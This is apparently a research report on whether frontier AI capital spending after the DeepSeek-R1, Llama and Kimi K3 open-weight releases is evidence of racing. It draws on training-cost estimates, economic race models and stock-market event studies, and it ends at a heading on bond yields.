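# Frontier AI capital spending after the DeepSeek-R1 and Llama releases as evidence on racing

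## The open releases, the spending and what racing means

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download and run. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's paid reasoning model, o1. A day later OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years (*Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17% as investors bet that the world would need fewer chips, although some of the largest buyers had said within the previous week that they would need far more.

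Chip sales kept growing. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) notes that Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. The later figure covers only one supplier and excludes spending on buildings and power.

Some people think the growth in spending shows that open competition is pushing AI developers to spend more and move faster than they otherwise would. Others attribute it to growing customer demand, plans that companies made before R1 existed, or a financial bubble. The dates alone do little to show which explanation is right. R1 is very unlikely to have caused Stargate, because a $500 billion venture takes too long to arrange, and DeepSeek had published the cost figure that alarmed investors a month before they reacted to it.

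### The main open releases

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes R1 as open weights but not truly open source because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. But R1's license allowed commercial use and let other developers train their own models on its outputs (DeepSeek, 2025).

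| Weights released | Model | Developer | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 405 billion parameters |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 671 billion parameters; the base model for R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | V3 with further training in reasoning |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta (US) | Meta's first new Llama generation after R1 |
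| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion parameters; on sale from 16 July |

The table leaves out many other releases. Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax all released open models in China after R1, and OpenAI released an open-weight family, GPT-OSS. In January 2025, Moonshot announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1 and with similar claims. Two days later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a model that undercut OpenAI's GPT-4o on price. Any estimate of R1's effect on spending has to separate it from the effects of these other releases.

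Kimi K3 mostly showed that one more company could supply a strong model, whereas R1 had shown how cheaply a developer could make and run one. When Moonshot announced K3, it conceded that the model trailed the best closed ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It promised to release the weights by 27 July and did so, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These prices were lower, but not dramatically so, and K3 also used more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Taboga concludes that K3's performance and price were both near the frontier.

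Giving away such an expensive product can make commercial sense. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations host the model on their own computers. An open model therefore still needs data centers, though its developer may not own them.

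### What R1 cost

Developers build a model like R1 in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict text, in this case 14.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. For R1-Zero, the experimental version that preceded R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question, checked them with automatic rules, and adjusted the model toward the answers that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's score on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

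The table below combines the costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) with those in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
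| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek's totals of $5.576 million for V3 and, later, $294,000 are estimates that multiply chip hours by an assumed rental price, not audited bills. DeepSeek said the V3 figure excluded its earlier research and its trial experiments on designs and data. The $294,000, which people usually quote as the cost of the RL stage, came out only in a later, peer-reviewed account, so the investors who sold in January 2025 had only the V3 figure.

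Some observers doubted even that figure. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked it from first principles. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and V3 activates 37 billion of its parameters for any one token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do the training in the reported 55 days while running at about 23% of their rated speed, which is an ordinary rate. Epoch AI found the claimed cost, if anything, high for a model of this design. It guessed that the reasoning stage cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported.

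The more serious objection is that the number covers only part of DeepSeek's costs. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared treating it as the full cost to taking one line of a bill of materials for the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, shared with the hedge fund that had founded it, and that it had spent about $1.6 billion in total on servers. These are an outside firm's estimates, but DeepSeek's own caveat that the number excludes research also supports the objection.

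Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also distinguishes the cost of one training run from the cost of a research program. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he took the $6 million figure for training DeepSeek-V3 at face value but disputed the comparisons people drew from it. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual rate of decline, which he put at about fourfold a year. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip export controls, so his ranking of the models should be treated with some caution. His distinction between the two kinds of cost does not depend on that ranking.

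DeepSeek still looks cheap when one training run is compared with another. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million in computing for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, the last of which is about 30 times the V3 figure. But the $5.6 million for V3 is not comparable with a technology company's annual investment, which buys the whole fleet of chips used for serving customers and running thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run. The rough figure of $1.6 billion is more useful for a question about spending.

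The prices for using the models were easier to verify. Developers sell inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, through an API that lets other companies' software use the model. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI listed o1 at $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. The models were close in quality. Of the 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek reported scores for both, o1 scored higher on six and R1 on five.

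Epoch AI thought that most of the price gap came from OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's very small one, and that little of it came from R1 being more efficient. Patel and colleagues also believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and pointed out that Google already had a cheaper reasoning model. If they are right, R1 threatened profit margins more than it threatened demand for chips. Since anyone could host R1, no seller could charge much more for it than the cost of renting the hardware to run it.

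### Three kinds of spending figure

News reports often use "AI spending" for three different quantities. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers, chips and power equipment. It appears in a company's accounts after the fact, so it is reliable but slow to show a change in plans. Guidance is the company's public forecast of its spending, which it revises each quarter. Guidance can change within weeks of a rival's release, so it is better for detecting a reaction, though a company may raise its forecast for many reasons at once. A commitment, such as Stargate's $500 billion, is a contract or pledge to spend later, which the company may stretch out, cut or never fulfill.

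The source of the capital spending also matters. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data-center fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. A frontier lab is a developer whose models are among the most capable at the time. Alphabet and Meta build both models and data centers. But a hyperscaler can also build a data center to rent out, for reasons that may have little to do with whose model is best.

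### Racing

In this report, racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a developer would if no rival could overtake it. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done in that case. Moving fast or spending a lot is not enough to count as racing. A company that doubles its data centers because its customers have doubled their usage is not racing. Companies can race without changing their capital spending, for example by cutting a month of safety testing to launch before a competitor.

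People who study AI risk worry about racing because safety work takes time. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, finding out why it misbehaves and fixing the cause can each take weeks or months, and a developer with a rival close behind loses customers and investors by delaying. If the model causes serious harm, much of it falls on people outside the company. Each developer therefore has a reason to accept somewhat more risk than it would without rivals, and its haste gives the others a reason to hurry too. The pressure grows if developers think a lead could become permanent. Amodei's essay raises the possibility that a country's temporary lead might become lasting because AI systems can eventually help to build better ones.

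In early February 2025, soon after R1 came out, Mercer and colleagues mentioned speculation that it would force OpenAI to rush its next release. Within two weeks of R1, OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, on 31 January, and a research tool, on 2 February. They described the reasoning model as a response to DeepSeek, but thought it too early to say whether OpenAI had rushed the research tool.

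### Three hypotheses

Open releases may have reduced racing. When people can download a model nearly as good as the best one for free, being first earns less, so companies have less reason to outspend each other to get there. A cheap training recipe might also persuade companies that they had ordered too many chips, which is roughly how investors reasoned in January 2025. If the releases did reduce racing, companies should have cut their spending guidance afterwards, or at least raised it more slowly than before. They might also have spent longer on testing.

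Another interpretation is that open release intensified racing. It brings new competitors close to the frontier and makes their methods public. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the new fact was "a new competitor", and predicted that many companies, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger models. If this interpretation is right, spending plans should rise after a release by more than customer demand or earlier plans can explain, the extra computing should go into better models, and the time between training and launch should shrink.

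The releases may also have made little difference to spending. Amodei's essay also gives the main argument for this view. He wrote that whenever training becomes more efficient, companies put the savings into smarter models, because more capable systems are so valuable. If he is right, DeepSeek's efficiency gain was part of a trend that companies had already planned for, and spending would have risen about as much without DeepSeek's gain.

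Continued growth in spending counts against the simplest version of the calming hypothesis, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two hypotheses, since both predict it. Racing may also have eased while spending rose, if the new data centers mostly serve customers. The effect may differ between releases, too. A model that makes AI cheaper, as R1 did, may change a rival's plans differently from one that adds another supplier at the going price.

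## What theory predicts open release does to racing

Open releases may calm a race by reducing the earnings from a lead, or intensify it by adding close rivals. Formal models support both views, and one recent model includes both effects.

### Why sharing might calm a race

In the forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, jessicata (2024) works out how much more a single company earns by upgrading its closed model when a weaker open one is free. Customers will pay only for the difference in value between the two. If the open model is worth $1.00 a day to each customer and the company's model is worth $1.50, the company can charge 50 cents a day. If it trains a new model worth $2.00, it can charge $1.00, so the upgrade earns an extra 50 cents per customer per day. The gain would be the same if the open model were worth $0.80 or $1.20, because the open model's value cancels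 out.

The result changes if the open model will soon improve enough to be worth $1.70. The company will then earn nothing without the upgrade and 30 cents with it, so the upgrade is worth 30 cents instead of 50. Some upgrades that would have covered their cost no longer do. jessicata concluded that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), feared that openness would intensify racing on balance, but he gave two more reasons why it might reduce racing. Companies may spend less on research if openness removes monopoly profits. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if a rival gets there first, also have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. This second reason requires a credible promise to share, and Bostrom points out that a company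 that can return to secrecy whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing.

The calming view also has advocates in current policy debates. In *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, Shao and Graylin (2026) want the United States and China to treat civilian AI as a global public good, with open models at its center, instead of running a "trillion-dollar zero-sum race". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, proposes that the two countries be highly transparent about their AI research, which Lawfare says is meant to prevent a race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the same plan would slow research directly and spread power across more companies and countries.

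### Why it might intensify one

Bostrom's main concern was that openness shrinks the leader's lead. He used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code and scientific ideas, which goes beyond releasing weights. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier. Bostrom imagines a leader that needs six extra months to make a powerful system safe. It could take that time and stay ahead if its lead were a year, but with a one-month lead it would fall behind a less careful developer. Having more developers near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

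The evidence on whether open weights create new frontier developers is mixed. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, a University of Florida working paper, concludes that open-source models have substantially lowered barriers to entry. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released its original LLaMA model. But in Habibi's theoretical model, only larger firms are likely to find it profitable to develop new models once good open ones exist. Open weights may therefore create many more companies that adapt models than companies that build them.

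It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's effect came from openness. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that R1 had added one Chinese company to the list. He said that whether DeepSeek stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. Anthropic made a related argument in 2026, giving more weight to chips and to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) than to open weights. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek would have been a close rival even without releasing R1's weights.

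The earnings argument assumes that companies care only about profit. In the example above, a company that did not upgrade went from earning 50 cents to earning nothing. A commenter under jessicata's post imagined a lab that would rather not advance capabilities as fast as possible. It can hold back while its current model is profitable, but once open models catch up, it has to stay ahead or go bankrupt. Another commenter considered a government that thinks it is too far behind to compete. An open model could bring its researchers close to the frontier and persuade it to start spending heavily, and it would care much less about lost profits than a company would.

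The size of the gap matters for companies too. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a developer that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. But when people played a simplified AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. An open release could move a developer from far behind to within reach of the leader, where it has a reason to take risks. The players had far less at stake than an AI company does, so the result is only suggestive.

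Some people who expect open release to speed up competition welcome it. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in July 2026 that open models copy the closed ones and keep margins under pressure, and that competition was essential to "keeping the race fast". An industry letter posted by Microsoft (2026) says America needs an open AI ecosystem that encourages competition, among other things. Supporters and critics can agree that open weights speed up development and still disagree about whether that is good.

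### Gan's model of a race

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines the prize for being early with the danger of going fast. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute, meaning its chips, data centers and electricity, among three uses:

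i + x + s = 1

Here i is the share that serves customers, x is the share for capability research (the "research share"), and s is the share for safety research. Gan fixes s at 5%, so a lab decides only how to split the rest between customers and capability research. A larger research share brings the finish forward, but with diminishing returns. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22, partly because the lab's stock of compute keeps growing in the meantime.

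Finishing early helps a lab win a commercial prize. Each month of head start raises its odds against a given rival by nearly 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Going faster also adds danger. Each month carries some chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, which destroys the future value of every lab, whichever one was responsible. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces this chance. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed at that level. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period and defines the value of a month, V, as how much one more month of delay reduces the total. A V of 1% means the total falls by 0.01.

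A lab keeps speeding up until the extra danger it counts equals its private gain. With N labs, each lab's own research produces one Nth of the industry's danger, so a lab that saves a month counts a cost of only V/N. Its gain has two parts. Earlier income is worth more, at a discount rate of r a month. The head start also improves the lab's chance at the prize, which is worth κ(N−1)π/N, where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. At the point where the lab stops speeding up:

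V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side is a hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least that high. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or about 8.3% a month

A common rule could instead set the same research share for all three labs to maximize their joint payoff. That payoff includes all of the danger, and speed doesn't improve the labs' joint chance of winning the prize, because one of them will win it at any pace. The hurdle therefore falls to r, or 0.25% a month. In Gan's calculations, the racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

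One lab cannot get the same result alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut their own shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan expects no slowing from the White House accord of September 2026 either, because the accord provides for safety audits but does not limit research shares.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but is not evidence that labs are in one. With a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and the shared danger would lead labs to spend more than half their compute on research even without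 a contest. The case for delay also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. If it did not, even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

### Full publication and extra rivals

Gan's Proposition 3 gives the strongest formal support for the view that open release calms racing. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier. Extra research by any lab then brings every lab's finish forward equally, so the lab gains no advantage in the contest and the term with κ disappears. The same research adds to everyone's danger and brings everyone's income forward in the same proportion, so each lab weighs the full danger against the discount rate. The condition becomes V = r, and the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

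Proposition 2 supports the view that open release intensifies racing. When another lab joins, the others have one more competitor whose chance at the prize they can take, and each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the danger. The prize's share of the total falls, but not by enough to stop the hurdle from rising.

| Labs | Prize share π | Hurdle per month | Research share | Months to finish | Catastrophe risk |
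|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |

This result depends on the table's assumption that, at any given research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0% for two, three and four labs. A fourth lab would then make the others race slightly less hard. Total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs would be creating danger.

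R1 resembles an extra lab much more than full publication. DeepSeek published weights and methods, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models closed, so there was no shared frontier. Gan gives several reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Research that labs keep private gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. That omission matters a great deal for R1 because DeepSeek was a foreign rival to the American labs.

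Companies tend to release models openly when they have little lead to give away. Habibi found that a model scoring 10 points higher than the best open one, on a 100-point benchmark, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that an established developer might hold back because the information it publishes can make it easier for its customers to switch to a competitor. They note that Meta, after years of releasing Llama's weights, withheld those of its 2026 model Muse Spark. The full publication in Proposition 3 would require the leading labs to share the findings they have the most reason to keep private.

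Even so, a partial release could calm the race by making the prize smaller or a head start less decisive. If customers can easily switch to a later model, κ is lower, and Gan finds that halving κ would cut the research share from 50% to 8%. A smaller prize can also offset an extra rival. Going from three labs to four raises the hurdle from 8.3% to 10.6%, but by Gan's formula it would stay at 8.3% if the newcomer also reduced the prize by about 37%. A larger reduction would slow the labs down. Under this model, R1 could therefore have either sped up or slowed the race, depending on how much of the leading labs' expected profit it destroyed, which company accounts do not show.

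### Other race models

An older, simpler model with no commercial market gives a similar answer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, each with some level of capability, that choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter called enmity, e, measures how much teams dislike losing to each other, and equals 1 when a rival's success would be as bad for a team as a disaster.

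If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the range over which capability varies, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams instead lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough.

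Open release could add teams, reveal what they can do, and narrow the differences in their capabilities, all of which raise the risk in the examples above. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, and less enmity makes teams safer. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. The model does not include spending, so it cannot predict how much the teams would invest.

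Economists have studied spending in patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for its research up front. Adding rivals makes each firm invest less, although the invention tends to arrive sooner because more firms are trying. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins, and adding rivals makes each firm spend more. AI companies make both kinds of payment. A company that builds a data center pays much of the cost in advance, while a lab that rents chips by the month can stop more easily. Patent-race theory therefore gives no single prediction for how a new rival affects each company's capital spending.

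*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a shared risk of disaster to this kind of race. In Gan's summary of the results, a low risk sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out, but firms find it harder to hold back together when capabilities are hidden. This implies that openness about capabilities helps, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually found such information dangerous. The difference makes sense because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, while firms that compete over time can watch each other and respond.

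A race can also affect how often companies launch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares competing developers with a cartel that maximizes their joint profit, and finds that the competitors release more often because each launch takes business from the others. But a planner who also counted the benefits that developers cannot charge for would want even more frequent releases. Whether racing is too fast for society therefore depends on how dangerous the models are.

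### What the theories predict for spending

Capital spending does not measure racing in Gan's model. Each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and racing means devoting more of it to capability research. Two labs with identical data centers and accounts could be putting 50% and 0.06% of their compute into capability research. The slower industry would also own more chips by the end. Compute grows eightfold in the 18 months of the race, and would grow nearly 3,000-fold in the 69 months under a common rule. The larger figure should not be taken literally, but it shows that total spending can be a very misleading measure of haste.

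Gan assumes this growth in compute and lists that assumption among the model's limits. Real companies choose how many chips to buy, and a race may well make them buy more. Bostrom's argument suggests one way this could happen. If everyone has the same algorithms, more computing power is one of the few remaining ways to get ahead. Openness about methods could then lead companies to compete on data centers instead of ideas. A sharp rise in spending after R1 would fit that account.

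Continued spending on frontier AI after an open release would also fit explanations without racing. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a developer with no competitors, which still pushes toward the frontier if the market value of more capable AI grows at least as fast as the energy needed to produce it. Amodei's argument that companies put any efficiency savings into smarter models does not depend on a rival either.

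The table lists what each mechanism implies, all else equal. All but the first predict or assume that capital spending rises, though they differ on what happens to racing. Even the first is consistent with spending that keeps growing, but more slowly. A clear fall in spending after the open releases would have been much more informative than a rise, because few of these mechanisms could have produced it.

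| Mechanism | Racing | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Free models reduce the earnings from a better closed one (jessicata) | Less | Falls or grows more slowly |
| All labs publish their findings at once (Gan) | Less | Keeps rising, by assumption |
| Another lab reaches the frontier (Gan) | Usually more | Keeps rising, by assumption |
| More rivals make each firm spend more as it goes (Lee and Wilde) | More | Rises |
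| Shared methods make computing power the main advantage (Bostrom) | More | Rises |
| Companies put efficiency savings into smarter models (Amodei) | No change | Rises |
| The value of capability keeps up with its energy needs (Gui and Dai) | None needed | Rises |

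## How stock and bond markets reacted to open releases

In Gan's model, the effect of an extra rival depends on how much of the leading labs' expected profit it destroys. Share prices give some evidence of this because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and investors can revise that estimate within days of a release. Bond prices reflect broader expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing across the economy.

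### How an event study works

An event study compares a price around a dated event with what the price would probably have been otherwise. The researcher first chooses an estimation window, usually some months of trading before the event, and measures how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for each day of the event.

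Suppose a chipmaker's share has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5. On the first day the market falls 2% and the share falls 10%. The expected return was −3%, so the abnormal return is −7%. On the second day the market rises 1% and the share rises 3.5%, an abnormal return of +2%. The cumulative abnormal return is −5%. To judge whether that is unusual, the researcher checks how much abnormal returns varied during the estimation window. If their standard deviation was 2% a day, it would be about 2.8% over two days. A fall of 5% is then about 1.8 standard deviations, slightly too small to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

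An event study works best when investors learn the news on a known date and nothing else moves the share price. R1 fits these conditions poorly. DeepSeek released it on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, a month after V3's training cost had become public. Nvidia also makes up a large part of the American stock indices, so its own fall pulls the market down. Subtracting the market's return from Nvidia's therefore removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

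### The sell-offs of January 2025 and July 2026

Investors focused mostly on chips in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée, who thought cheap, powerful models could undermine the case for investing in the whole AI supply chain, which was driven by a few hyperscalers' spending. The losses spread well beyond Nvidia. Another Fortune (2025) article reported that shares in TSMC, a leading chip manufacturer, fell more than 15%, while its supplier ASML fell nearly 8% and Oracle, one of Stargate's main investors, fell about 15%.

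Taboga compares this episode with the reaction to Kimi K3 eighteen months later. The table gives some of his figures, each of which is the change in closing price from the first date to the last.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
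| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | n/a | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga thinks R1 brought news about the cost of producing AI, which implied that analysts' forecasts of chip sales were too high. He interprets the reaction to K3 as a response to news of one more credible supplier at the going price, which would hurt companies selling similar models most. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open models, but they have large cloud, advertising or retail businesses as well, and their shares hardly moved.

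The January figures for Amazon and Meta fit this interpretation too. Both buy enormous numbers of chips and may gain if they can get the same result with fewer. By July 2026 investors seem to have been more worried about what these companies could charge for AI.

Taboga warns that these returns are not estimates of what either release caused. He did not subtract an expected return, and he calls the exact boundaries of his windows somewhat arbitrary. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Because other news could have pushed prices in either direction, he does not treat the declines as even upper limits on the releases' effects.

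Contemporary reports support Taboga's caution. Fortune (2026) noted that chip shares were already falling before K3 came out. TSMC lost 7% on 17 July although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* cited existing worries about rising capital spending and about circular financing among the hyperscalers. It also attributed part of the fall to K3 achieving its results with less computing than American models. On that explanation, the market's reaction to K3 was more like its reaction to R1 than Taboga suggests.

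Zhipu's 35% fall is especially hard to interpret. Early investors could sell 25.68 million of its shares from 8 July, and only about 11.74 million had been freely tradable before then, according to FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution*. MiniMax faced a similar release of shares a day later. The two companies had lost more than HK$400 billion in market value before these dates. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs still linked their falls after K3's launch to concern about prices and how long any Chinese model could stay in the lead. Both explanations could be right, because a share with many willing sellers may fall further on bad news.

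Besides the reason Taboga gives, Nvidia's shares may have fallen less in July because investors, who had seen chip sales keep growing after R1, were slower to believe that a strong Chinese model would reduce them. Two episodes are too few to separate the effect of this experience from the effect of the difference between the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most for the theory, had no share price in either episode. For July 2026, Taboga uses futures on cryptocurrency exchanges that let traders bet on the companies' value before they list. OpenAI's fell 5.0% and Anthropic's 1.8%. In Gan's model, a fourth lab would have to shrink the prize by about 37% to stop the other three from racing harder. Both falls were much smaller, but futures prices are a poor measure of the prize. Few people may trade these contracts, and traders may have expected a rival like K3 long before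 it arrived.

### Which companies gained from R1

More formal event studies of R1 find that investors expected some companies to benefit. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) compared 733 American companies that had mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls in 2023 or 2024 with 2,741 that had not. The sample excluded AI developers and hardware makers. Between 21 and 28 January 2025, the companies that had mentioned generative AI earned abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others. The expected returns accounted for market movements, company size and share price relative to book value.

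Zhao attributes the gain to lower costs and better privacy, since a company can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to a supplier. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money and for those with more secrets to protect, as this explanation predicts. The gain did not reverse over the following month. Zhao ran two placebo tests, one on the six trading days before the release and one on companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI. Neither gave a significant result.

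These checks make the study more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it still covers only one event. If investors moved money from chipmakers to software companies that week, hundreds of software shares would have risen together and would be closer to one observation than to hundreds. Zhao partly addresses this by comparing companies within the same industry. The study's estimate that R1 created about $200 billion of value for users is less reliable. It applies the average gain to the companies' combined market value, most of which probably belongs to large companies, but the effect was stronger for small ones.

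AI providers and hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6% over the same days. This group mixes companies with different interests, including Nvidia, Meta, Apple and ordinary electronics makers. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a narrower event study from New York University, found a significant negative reaction among American semiconductor shares, with specialized AI companies losing more than larger ones. The study confirms that chip shares did badly but adds little about why. Its design is weaker than Zhao's for this question because chipmakers share customers and suppliers, so any other bad news about chips that week would have hit them all and looked like an effect of R1.

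By contrast, *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* (2025), an event study of 152 Chinese companies, found that R1's release raised the prices of AI-related shares in the short term, with more volatility among companies further up the supply chain. Zhao also found a larger gain for users of generative AI in China than in the United States. Together, the studies suggest that investors expected R1 to move profits from the companies that supply AI to those that use it, and to some extent from America to China.

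Releases from the leading labs have tended to help AI-related shares. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by AI exposure, measured by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Around releases by frontier providers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after further adjustments. The response to other releases was weaker. R1 was therefore unusual because it was near the frontier, yet its release hurt the shares of many of the companies most closely associated with AI.

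### Bond yields around open and closed releases

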